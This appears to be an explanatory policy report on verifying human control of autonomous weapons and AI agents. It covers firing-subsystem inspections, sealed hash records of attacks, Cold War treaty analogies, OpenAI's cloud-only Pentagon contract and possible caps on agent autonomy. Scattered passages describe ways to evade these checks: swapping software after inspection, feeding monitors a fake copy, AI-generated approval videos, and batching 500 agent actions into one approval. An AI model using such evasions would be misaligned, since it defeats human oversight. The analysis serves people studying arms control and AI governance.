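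Talks can also take the place of stronger rules. Switzerland, which presided over the Geneva conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but Stop Killer Robots said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disputes. The new mandate goes further by requiring the experts to draft an instrument, but the states that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

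The UN advisory board wants measures on emerging technologies to complement existing frameworks, not replace them, and it no longer thinks transparency alone is enough to hold governments to account. But no verified agreement on human control of weapons exists for these measures to complement. Governments still have good reason to use the incident channel and adopt rules of conduct, because these can prevent accidents even between states that are lying to each other. But a bare promise of human control should have almost no effect on how a rival plans its forces.

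## Inspecting weapons before use and auditing records afterwards

To check a declaration, inspectors need access either to the weapons or to records of how soldiers used them. Mittelsteadt has proposed a way to inspect a drone before use without reading most of its software. Gubrud and Altmann propose checking the records of attacks months afterwards, without inspecting the software.

### Opening only the firing system

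An army would almost certainly refuse to let foreigners read all of a drone's software, and they might learn little from it anyway. Even engineers struggle to decipher software that an AI system has learned from data. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet give evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Mittelsteadt's proposal avoids both problems because inspectors would not try to understand the AI at all. They would only find out whether it could fire the weapon. A drone consists of many subsystems, such as navigation, sensors, communications and firing, which an operating system coordinates. An inspection would have four steps:

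1. The parties agree on which functions a human must control. For a human-authorization rule, the main one is releasing a weapon.
2. The owner keeps most subsystems secret, usually including the operating system. Inspectors assume that each of these "quarantine zones" contains AI, whether or not it does.
3. The owner opens the firing subsystem as a "verification zone". Inspectors examine its code and wiring and check that it contains no AI.
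4. Inspectors trace every route by which a command can reach the firing subsystem. If any route starts in a quarantine zone, the drone fails, because an AI there could give the order. If every route leads back through open subsystems to a human, the drone passes.

To pass inspection, the owner has to separate the zones, either by leaving out any physical connection between them or by making all commands go through a "checkpoint", a short program that rejects commands from unauthorized sources. Mittelsteadt thinks a checkpoint could be simple enough for an inspector to understand. The checkpoint could also block only some messages, so that a navigation AI could send target coordinates but not the command to fire.

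A drone could therefore pass inspection even if its AI chose every target, as long as only the operator could send the final command to fire. Inspectors would have confirmed that a human must approve the shot, but not that the human would meaningfully assess the target first.

The radio link is harder. Every command from a remote operator arrives through the communications subsystem, which an army would probably want to keep secret. Under the rule in step 4, the drone would then fail. To solve this, the operator's key could attach a code to each firing command. The radio could relay this code but not create it, and the checkpoint would reject any command without it. Inspectors would also have to examine the console, since a program there could otherwise use the key to send a command with nobody present.

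Many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up in this way, and a checkpoint might slow them down. Mittelsteadt expects armies to make the changes gradually as they build new systems. One new US program, for uncrewed planes called Collaborative Combat Aircraft that are meant to fly with fighters, embeds legal and operational constraints from the outset, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But those constraints are for the US military to check, and it has not offered to show them to rivals.

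A cruder inspection would look only for specialized AI chips. It would reveal fewer secrets, because an inspector learns little about a chip's design by looking at it. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, an AI probably does not control it. But ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. Finding an AI chip elsewhere in the drone would not show that an AI controls firing, because a remotely controlled drone may use one to navigate. Mittelsteadt recommends the method only as a first pass, to pick out systems that need a closer look.

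### Keeping an inspected weapon unchanged

An army could change the software as soon as the inspectors left, so Mittelsteadt adds ways to detect a change. One uses a hash, a short code that a mathematical function computes from data. The function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the text.

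An inspector would hash the approved software, keep the hash and compare it with a new one on the next visit. If the two matched, the inspector could tell, without a copy of the software, that it was the same. Since an army could restore the approved version before each visit, Mittelsteadt also suggests fitting each weapon with a device that hashes the software from time to time and broadcasts the result.

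Such a device may give away a drone's position if it broadcasts during a mission. It also has to read the software that is actually running, and an army might feed it a copy of the approved version while running another. Legitimate updates change the hash too, so an army that updated its drones every month would need inspectors to approve 12 versions a year. Inspectors could ignore many of these updates if they hashed only the firing subsystem.

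Mittelsteadt's other monitoring method relies on the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run code. A sensor attached to the drone would learn the usual patterns and report unfamiliar ones. The sensor would not need access to the code, and the patterns would be too garbled for inspectors to reconstruct the drone's algorithms from them. In research funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency, a similar system detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time.

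That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which could be a serious problem. Suppose sensors on 500 drones each take a reading every hour, or 12,000 readings a day. If one in 1,000 is a false alarm, inspectors would have 12 to investigate every day. Mittelsteadt warns that aging circuits, power lines and radar jamming all alter the emissions, and that an AI model that keeps learning might too. Malicious software is also foreign to the device it infects, whereas an automatic mode could use the same tracking and firing code as the permitted mode. The only difference might be that it doesn't wait for the operator, which would be much harder to detect.

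### How much an inspection gives away

Armies resist inspection partly because inspectors may learn things that would help in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. The first state will keep a deal only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*τ* is the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given period, and *λ* is the chance that cheating succeeds in that period. *G* is the gain from success, *k* is the cost of cheating, and *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. *δ* is the weight the states give to the next period compared with this one. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. The left side is the most the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that cheating becomes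 known. The model assumes that successful cheating always becomes known, because a state with new weapons wants its rival to know about them.

The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would gain more by attacking, or by arming itself, than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum. A deal with inspections is possible only if

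*τ*min ≤ *τ*max

For an automatic mode that already exists, the minimum is high, since *k* is close to zero and *λ* is close to 1. The model may even understate this minimum, because an army might prefer to keep the mode secret, in which case succeeding would not expose the mode and only monitoring could detect it.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the maximum is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in some of the presidential palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.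 Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if Iraq could have opened up safely. Nobody can test that claim, but the case shows that a government may refuse inspection even when it is complying.

Limiting what inspectors see can lower the risk. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In 1986 the Americans began to focus on a narrower plan to station inspectors at one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military objected to inspection more to hide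 waste and incompetence than to protect its strength.

Letting inspectors examine only the firing subsystem is a similar compromise, and it probably solves much of the secrecy problem. A rival that knew which commands a drone accepts might find it easier to jam or imitate them. But the army could reveal how the checkpoint works and keep its keys secret, as banks do with encryption.

Partial inspection does not stop an army from changing the software afterward, a problem that did not arise with the factory sensor. Continuous monitoring would mean carrying a foreign device on every mission, which brings back the fear of giving away secrets.

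Coe and Vaynman suggest giving full access to a neutral body that would report only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to trust this body to report honestly and to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to do.

Independent checks are uncommon. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, even though satellites and other sensors improved over those years. Better technology alone therefore does not produce such agreements. Wan and colleagues think these agreements require some trust between rivals at a time when both feel vulnerable.

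### A sealed record of each attack

An army might find it easier to hand over an old record than to open a weapon it still uses. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a scheme based on such records in 2013, and Altmann updated it in 2024. An international treaty organization would run it. For a remotely controlled drone, it would work like this:

1. The army registers all its remotely controlled weapons. Each console and each weapon carries a sealed recording device, called a "glass box" because its hardware and software are public.
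2. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the army's own equipment records what the screen showed, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored in physical keys without which the weapon would not work.
3. The army keeps the full record. The glass box on the console stores only a hash of it and the time of the command.
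4. The glass box on the weapon logs the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the console's hash over the radio link, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes on periodic visits, or the organization downloads them over a secure connection.
6. Months later, the organization asks for the original records of certain attacks, hashes them and compares the results with the stored hashes. If anyone has changed even one bit of a record, its hash will not match.

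Comparing the times recorded by the weapon and the console provides another check. If the weapon fired at 14:02:08 and the console logged the command at 14:02:10, the command cannot have caused the shot.

The hashes reveal nothing about tactics, so an enemy who stole the whole database would gain no useful intelligence. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. The delay, which Altmann suggests should last months but probably not much longer than a year, also reduces the secrecy problem without removing it. A year-old video no longer shows where an army's units are, but it still shows how well the army's cameras see at night. Wars can also last much longer than a year, as the one in Ukraine has, and an army may refuse to hand over anything until the fighting ends.

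### How many records to check

The organization could choose attacks at random. If a share *f* of the recorded attacks lacked human authorization and auditors examined *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

If *f* is 1 percent, 100 audits would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one unauthorized attack, and 300 audits would have a 95 percent chance. The table gives the chances for other cases.

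| Share of recorded attacks without authorization | 100 audits | 300 audits | 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 percent | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 percent | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01 percent | 1% | 3% | 26% |

These chances hardly depend on the total number of attacks, if that number is much larger than the number of audits. An organization could therefore audit a very large drone force with a fairly small staff. The army would also have to prepare every record properly, because it would hand over the hashes before learning which attacks the auditors would choose.

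But random audits detect common violations more reliably than rare ones, so many violations could have occurred even if an audit found none. If an army made 200,000 attacks in a year and 0.1 percent of them, or 200, lacked authorization, a random audit of 300 attacks would probably miss all 200.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize an unauthorized attack when they see its record. If they recognized only half of these attacks, 300 audits would have a 78 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent violation rate. If they recognized one in ten, the chance would fall to 26 percent.

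Missing records would be another weakness, since consoles burn and disks fail in war. Suppose an honest army loses 5 percent of its records. Auditors who asked for 300 would expect about 15 to be missing, give or take four. If a cheating army lost the same share and also claimed to have lost the records of its unauthorized attacks, another 1 percent of the total, auditors would find about 18 missing, which would not look suspicious. A treaty would have to set a limit on missing records and treat anything above it as a breach.

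Auditors could do better by selecting suspicious attacks to audit, such as those in which drones reacted implausibly fast. Altmann would allow audits on challenge for this purpose, but governments may be reluctant to ask for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets members demand challenge inspections, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

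### Undeclared weapons and wreckage

Auditors cannot find an attack that left no hash, however many records they sample. If an army kept 50 unregistered drones for autonomous attacks, audits would reveal none of those attacks. Inspectors would also miss these drones if they examined only the ones the army showed them.

Hiding such drones would not be very hard. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from a NATO-affiliated air power center, points out that armies could disguise military uncrewed systems as civilian ones. The military purpose of some may become clear only when someone uses them. Simple autonomous weapons also don't require a special factory. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

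Many undeclared drones would end up in enemy hands. Kallenborn writes that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and that they need so many because they lose so many. Investigators can collect the wrecks and look for flight logs, images and video. They can also trace the parts, as the organization Conflict Armament Research already does. If a drone has no means of receiving remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously.

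Kallenborn also says that the lack of a specialized AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. That seems overstated for small drones, since Mittelsteadt warns that ordinary processors may be enough for them.

Wreckage would be more useful if the treaty also required registration. An armed drone found without a registered number or glass box would be evidence of a breach even if investigators could not read its software, just as an unlisted missile would have been under New START. If investigators could extract the software from a registered drone, they could hash it and compare the hash with that of the approved version.

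Investigators will often be unable to extract the data from a recovered drone. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* adds that custom-built and heavily modified drones are harder to analyze. The country that recovers a drone is usually the enemy of the country that launched it, so it has a motive to tamper with the evidence. An accusation would be more convincing if a neutral laboratory had received the drone unopened. Even then, the accused government could say that a militia had built the drone from commercial parts.

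### Weapons destroyed in use

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, where equipment would compute both hashes. This preserves a record but removes an independent check, because a device on the weapon would no longer compute the hash of the weapon's data.

The record might also stop before impact. If jamming cut the link during the final dive, the control station would receive nothing about the last few seconds. Some drones use machine vision to steer themselves at the end, even when a human has chosen the target. The record could then show that an operator approved an attack on a truck, but not that the drone hit the truck rather than the bus next to it. Altmann says the rules for such weapons still have to be worked out.

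Inspectors can examine a drone before use even if it will be destroyed in the attack. The inspection could show whether the drone needs a human command to start an attack and whether it can change targets afterward. But an army that uses thousands of these drones a month could show inspectors only a sample, and nobody could check the others once they had exploded.

### Staged and hurried approvals

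A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since the attack, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army could let software order an attack and attach an AI-generated video of an operator's hands, and the glass box would seal that false record just as it would a true one.

Faking many records would still be difficult. Each fake would have to be ready at the moment of the command, because the glass box fixes the time and the hash. Auditors could look for patterns across hundreds of records, such as one operator's key being used to approve attacks for 30 hours without a break, or the same hand movements in two videos. They could also interview operators, although the army would probably choose which ones.

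The records would be more helpful in detecting approvals that are real but careless. Auditors could see what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it, which an inspector could not learn from examining the drone alone. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a treaty could require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select a target, when there is any doubt about which one is meant, and another to start the attack. If an operator took both actions within a second of a target's appearance, the auditors would have good reason to investigate.

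Some bad decisions would still look proper in an audit. On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. A Military Times investigation cited by Wan and colleagues attributed the strike to a probable targeting failure. Maven, the Pentagon's AI-driven intelligence platform, had used outdated data that listed the school as a military compound. A full record of such an attack might show a human approving a plausible target after a reasonable delay. It would help investigators find out who had relied on the old data, but it would not show a breach of a rule requiring human authorization.

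### Nuclear launch

Auditing records would be of little use for nuclear launches, because even the first unauthorized launch could be the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent.

Undeclared weapons are less of a problem when inspecting nuclear launchers before use, because nuclear powers have far fewer launchers than drones and rivals already know where many of them are. But inspectors would have to trace every route by which a launch order could reach a missile, including emergency routes such as the Soviet Perimeter rockets. An enemy would want the same information so that it could block or imitate an order, and a backup system is most useful when the enemy does not know how to disable it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the most access a nuclear power could safely allow is probably well below the least its rival would need.

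Sealed records could still be somewhat useful for exercises and false alarms. A government could record how its officers handled a false warning and show the record to a rival a year later. The rival would learn whether people had questioned the computer. It might also learn what the warning sensors could and could not detect, and that risk would make many governments unwilling to take part. Such records also would not show what would happen in a real crisis.

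### Newer designs and the lack of trials

In 2024 Altmann wrote that the sealed-record scheme needed more research, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. Engineers could first test the glass boxes in simulations, and governments could later join hardware trials, as Britain and Norway did for nuclear disarmament. No such trial seems to have taken place since. Mittelsteadt's design also relies on a hashing device and a radiation sensor that were theoretical in 2021. The case for both proposals therefore rests on reasoning about how the parts should work and on tests of similar technology built for other purposes.

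*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a newer design that would register each autonomous system and the exact state of its software. A legal review would apply only to that version, and the system could lose its permission to operate after an unauthorized update. Commanders would approve mission plans with a cryptographic signature. For some kinds of attack, several designated officers would each have a separate legal interlock, and the system could use force only if all the interlocks allowed it.

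The design does not yet cover lethal autonomous weapons, which are left to a later paper. Auditors would also discover a forbidden change only at the next scheduled check. A rule requiring human authorization faces a bigger difficulty, because the system would apply the commander's judgment to each attack by carrying out prewritten instructions at machine speed. A perfect record could then show that every required permission was in place even though nobody had looked at the target.

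Governments have shown little interest in building a verification system, and the draft UN text on autonomous weapons does not provide for one. SIPRI (2025) reports that Morris Tidball-Binz, a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, recommended in 2024 that states monitor the use of these weapons and make sure every use can be attributed to someone. Stop Killer Robots has asked negotiators to restore language on traceability, which would at least encourage armies to keep the records an audit needs.

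An army could start doing this without a treaty. Altmann suggests that states could give their hashes to a trusted intermediary as a confidence-building measure. If an enemy later accused an army of an autonomous attack, the army could release the video and the operator's commands, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered them since the day of the attack.

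## Limiting something visible in place of automation

Sealed records and partial inspections need an army's cooperation, which armies have shown little interest in giving. Negotiators could instead use a substitute limit, which restricts something outsiders can already see in place of something they can't. For example, negotiators worried about drones that choose their own targets could ban all armed drones below a certain weight.

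A substitute limit can forbid harmless things and miss harmful ones. Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones, of which 100 can attack without human approval. A ban on armed drones under 25 kilograms removes 600 of them, including 80 of the autonomous ones. The army loses 520 drones that would have complied with a human-authorization rule and keeps 20 that would not. Those 20 may soon become 400, because the army can load the same software onto all its heavier drones. Negotiators therefore have to consider how easily an army could get around the limit, as well as which weapons it removes at first.

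### Cold War rules about what a missile might carry

By the 1970s some long-range missiles could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Satellites could not count those warheads, but each side could watch the other's flight tests. The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, based its counting rule on those tests.

Under the agreed statements in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), if a country had tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if the country had also tested the type with a single warhead. The parties agreed to count every long-range missile launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles.

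Suppose a country had 300 missiles of a type tested with multiple warheads, but put only one warhead on 100 of them. All 300 would still count toward the ceilings in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which allowed 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles in total and 820 on land. This rule would overcount by 100 missiles, but it would miss few, because a military would be unlikely to rely on a multiple-warhead missile it had never tested. The treaty also barred both sides from testing existing land-based types with more warheads than before, and from deliberately hiding things from each other's satellites and sensors.

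Aircraft were a different problem, because a tanker can look like a bomber. SALT II exempted a plane built like a heavy bomber only if it had "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features, such as a missing bomb bay, showing that it cannot do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The negotiators also exempted the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, in its configuration at the time. SALT II never entered into force, because the US Senate did not approve it.

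The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of medium-range ground-launched missiles, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. A ban on only the nuclear-armed missiles would have left armies some useful conventional ones but would have been harder to verify, as Scharre and Lamberth note about such treaties. Once the whole class had been eliminated, any remaining missile of that class was a violation. Inspectors needed neutron measurements only because one permitted type resembled a banned one. The treaty did not cover missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft.

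Both treaties relied on a close link between something visible and something hidden. A country that wanted more warheads on each missile needed new flight tests, and a country that wanted nuclear warheads on medium-range land-based missiles needed the missiles themselves. A drone's software is much less closely linked to its appearance.

### Visible limits on automated weapons

Altmann judges that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best option for verification. Like the INF Treaty, it would ban the vehicle whatever was inside. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the places under a wing or fuselage where weapons attach), and could also observe exercises. But Altmann concludes that it is too late for such a ban, because too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. Armed groups have also used drones in conflicts in at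 least nine African countries, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.

The table compares five narrower limits.

| Limit | What an inspector would see | Permitted uses lost | How a violator could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No small armed drones | Size, weight and weapon mounts | Small drones that a person controls | Build slightly larger drones, or arm civilian ones |
| A crew aboard every armed vehicle | Seats and controls | All remotely controlled weapons | Let weapons on a crewed vehicle fire automatically |
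| A working communications link | An antenna, and a drone that responds to commands | Attacks on preset targets by drones without a link | Keep the link but stop waiting for commands |
| No specialized AI chips | The circuit boards | Some navigation and image processing | Use ordinary processors, or change the boards after the visit |
| Rules on outward behavior | Distance, speed and warning signals | Few | Change the software when a war starts |

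Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning small armed drones to prevent swarms that attack people. Armies that already use such drones in huge numbers would lose a great deal by giving them up. Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat unarmed drones. SALT II required unarmed pilotless aircraft to look different from cruise missiles, and forbade converting them into long-range cruise missiles. That was practical when few such aircraft existed. Today a parcel-delivery drone could probably carry a grenade, and an army at war could convert thousands of them.

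A crew requirement would burden armies even more, and a crew's presence does not show that the crew decides anything. For example, warships with hundreds of sailors aboard carry the American Phalanx gun, which can shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

The communications link looks more promising, since a drone needs one to wait for a human command before firing, but having a link doesn't guarantee that the drone will wait. An inspector could jam the link during a trial and check that the drone holds its fire, but this would show only how the software behaved that day. Armies that kept to the limit would also want equipment that looks suspicious. DroneDJ (2026) points out that interference and limited bandwidth force each drone in a swarm to carry a lot of processing power and act partly on its own. An army that used this power only to keep its drones in formation would have much the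 same hardware as one that used it to choose targets.

Banning AI chips from drones would work only if autonomous attack required them and governments could control the supply, as Scharre and Lamberth say. Small drones may not need them. A drone could also send its pictures to a computer elsewhere, which an inspector of the drone would not see. (Limits on the chips in large data centers are easier to monitor, because those chips are concentrated in fewer places.)

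Rules on outward behavior restrict states the least because they do not limit automation. Scharre and Lamberth propose rules for how autonomous ships act near other vessels, and perhaps for how armed systems signal that they are about to escalate. Like the 1972 rules for American and Soviet ships, these could prevent accidents, but checking compliance with them would miss nearly every breach of a rule requiring human authorization. They also could not cover AI in nuclear command systems, because rivals cannot observe how those systems behave.

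Only the first two limits in the table would remove many autonomous weapons, and armies would resist those two most. Behavior rules therefore seem the most realistic option for conventional weapons, even though they would not show whether a human approved an attack.

### Keeping warheads away from missiles

For nuclear forces, storing warheads apart from missiles is a much better substitute. If a state does this, as China mostly does, no computer can start a nuclear attack by itself, because any missile it launched would carry no warhead. Crews would first have to fetch and mount one, which takes hours. The Soviet Perimeter system was designed to bypass the crews at the silos, but it would still have needed crews to mount the warheads if they had been stored separately.

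Other states could check the separation without learning how a warhead is built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that crews expose the front ends of missiles when a foreign satellite passes overhead at an agreed time. Satellite images would not distinguish real warheads from decoys, so the count would give only an upper limit on real warheads. This would not matter if the agreed number were zero, since a decoy would also be a violation. The proposal also uses satellite radar to look for undeclared activity around storage sites. Inspectors on the ground could open a few missiles at random and search nearby buildings for hidden warheads.

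Keeping warheads separate from missiles also stops a president from ordering a quick launch after careful thought, which a human-authorization rule would allow. Separation would have been very effective against a false alarm on an ordinary day, like the one a training tape caused in 1979. But it protects only while the warheads stay in storage, because an automatic system could launch them once crews had mounted them in a war.

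One objection is that separating warheads from missiles makes a first strike easier. If a country has 300 armed missiles in 300 silos, an attacker needs at least 300 warheads to destroy them. If the country stores its warheads in six bunkers instead, 12 attacking warheads might be enough, two for each bunker. The country could spread its warheads among more bunkers, but inspectors would then have more places to watch.

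A crisis could also start a race to re-arm. Suppose two rivals each need six hours to mount their first warheads, and each would notice the other's preparations after two. If one starts at midnight, it is armed at 6 a.m. The other notices at 2 a.m. and is armed at 8 a.m., so for two hours only one side can launch a nuclear attack. In terms of Nitze's standard,

*D* + *R* = 2 + 6 = 8 hours, while *B* = 6 hours

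If mounting took both sides 48 hours, diplomats would have more time to intervene, but the side that started first would still be armed two hours earlier. Both might start mounting for fear of being second. The danger shrinks only if each side has another way to respond, such as weapons that would survive an attack.

For many states those weapons are on submarines, where keeping warheads separate from missiles is hardest. A submarine at sea would have to return to port to collect warheads from a bunker, and an enemy can find it there. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it could hardly accept the rule.

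Exempting submarines would help with the other two objections, because a state with armed submarines at sea could retaliate even if its rival re-armed first. But the exemption would leave some of the most powerful weapons outside the limit, and only procedures and crews would prevent automatic launch from submarines. States with few submarines, or noisy ones, might also see the deal as unfair. Separation therefore looks most practical for the land-based missiles of states that also have secure submarines.

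### A contract that keeps AI in the cloud

At least one military AI contract in 2026 relied on a substitute limit, which restricts where the models run. On February 27, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the models will run only in the cloud, on servers in data centers, and not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", and says it is confident that its models cannot power them.

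OpenAI can check the cloud rule, which gives it an advantage over the limits on drones. The company runs the safety software around its models, including programs that screen how people use them, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But confirming where a model runs would be easier than finding out what happens to its answers. If the model returns a set of coordinates, the company may not know whether an analyst or a weapon receives them.

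The rule also blocks some harmless uses, such as translation on a ship that has lost its connection. A more serious problem is that a drone could still consult a model over a network. Anthropic, a rival AI company whose own talks with the Pentagon had just collapsed, considered the same solution and rejected it for this reason, according to reporting by *The Atlantic* summarized in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. The Pentagon also has a program to move cloud computing closer to the fighting, which makes cloud and edge harder to distinguish.

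The cloud rule makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but OpenAI overstates its effect in claiming that its models cannot power any of them. A drone swarm over a heavily jammed front line could not depend on a distant server, but a drone circling a building in undefended airspace could, since a few seconds' delay would hardly matter.

A model can also contribute to an autonomous weapon without flying it. Two weeks before the agreement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported on a separate Pentagon competition in which OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones. Bloomberg's sources said the technology would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticized the company's promise that its technology would not "direct"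 autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that she thought this wording could allow a model to be part of such a weapon if it did not make the final decision.

The passage OpenAI published from its Pentagon contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause may exclude very little. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's policies even if they change later, but today's policies do not include that requirement.

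Outsiders have struggled to find out even what the Pentagon and OpenAI signed. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) in March, the scope of the safeguards was uncertain because the contract was not public. The news site The Intercept later sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The pages include a contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks.

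Another document, an expansion of a 2025 deal with OpenAI, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". According to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. A foreign government would have even less reason to trust the terms of such a contract.

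OpenAI's cloud rule limits where the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models, but it does not stop the Pentagon from putting another company's model on a drone. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put their AI on its classified networks, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, wants to give swarms of armed drones more autonomy and came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle, according to SecurityWeek.

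## What an agreement capping AI autonomy would limit

An autonomy cap would limit how much AI systems may do without human approval, whether an army, a laboratory or an ordinary company uses them. Negotiators would first have to decide what to measure, because a model has no fixed amount of autonomy.

### One model, several degrees of autonomy

Someone who asks an AI model a question in a chat window decides what to do with the answer. If a programmer connects the same model to a code editor, a command line and the internet, it becomes part of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions of its own. The programmer can make the agent ask for approval before each action or let it work all night without asking.

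The autonomy of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, depends heavily on its settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which the agent asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users could instead confine it to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or turn off all approval prompts with a single option. Since August 2026, the default for individual and team subscribers has been "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions and asks the user for approval much less often.

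An inspector who tested the model would learn what it can do, but not how much its users let it do. The time horizon, the best-known metric for AI agents, also measures ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, defines it as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

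The 27 hours is how long the job would take a person, not how long a model works unattended. An agent might finish that job in 90 minutes, which would satisfy a two-hour cap on unattended work. Another agent that checked a web page for price changes every minute for a month would break the cap, even though its task is simple.

### How much users let agents do

A February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions provides some of the few measurements of AI autonomy in practice. Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention after many prompts.

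People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40 percent. All of those sessions would have breached a rule requiring a person to approve every action.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions of use, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. A cap that required approval of each step would forbid this kind of supervision, even where it works better than clicking through prompts.

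In a study reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. But the data cover only Anthropic's product, and the company collected them before auto mode became the default. No outsider could have compiled the data without Anthropic's records. If an army or a business runs a downloaded model on its own computers, even the model's developer may have no record of what it does.

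### Possible units for a cap

The table compares five things that an agreement could limit.

| What the cap limits | Who holds the evidence | How to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Listed actions without human approval | Whoever runs the agent's software | Bundle many actions into one request |
| Unattended running time | Whoever runs the servers | Have someone press "continue" every hour |
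| Agents per supervisor | The employer | Count an agent and all its helpers as one |
| Access to money or networks | The agent's owner, and also banks and network operators | Have a person make whatever payments the agent requests |
| Share of AI research done without people | The developer | Have a researcher sign off on everything |

A list of actions that need human approval comes closest to the human-authorization rule for weapons. It might cover sending money, deleting other people's data and starting a large training run. But an agent can write a program that takes 500 actions and ask permission to run it once. If the rule requires approval only of the program, the user has to understand code that few people would read closely, but if it requires approval of each action, the user gets 500 prompts and will probably stop reading them, as an officer may stop checking targets.

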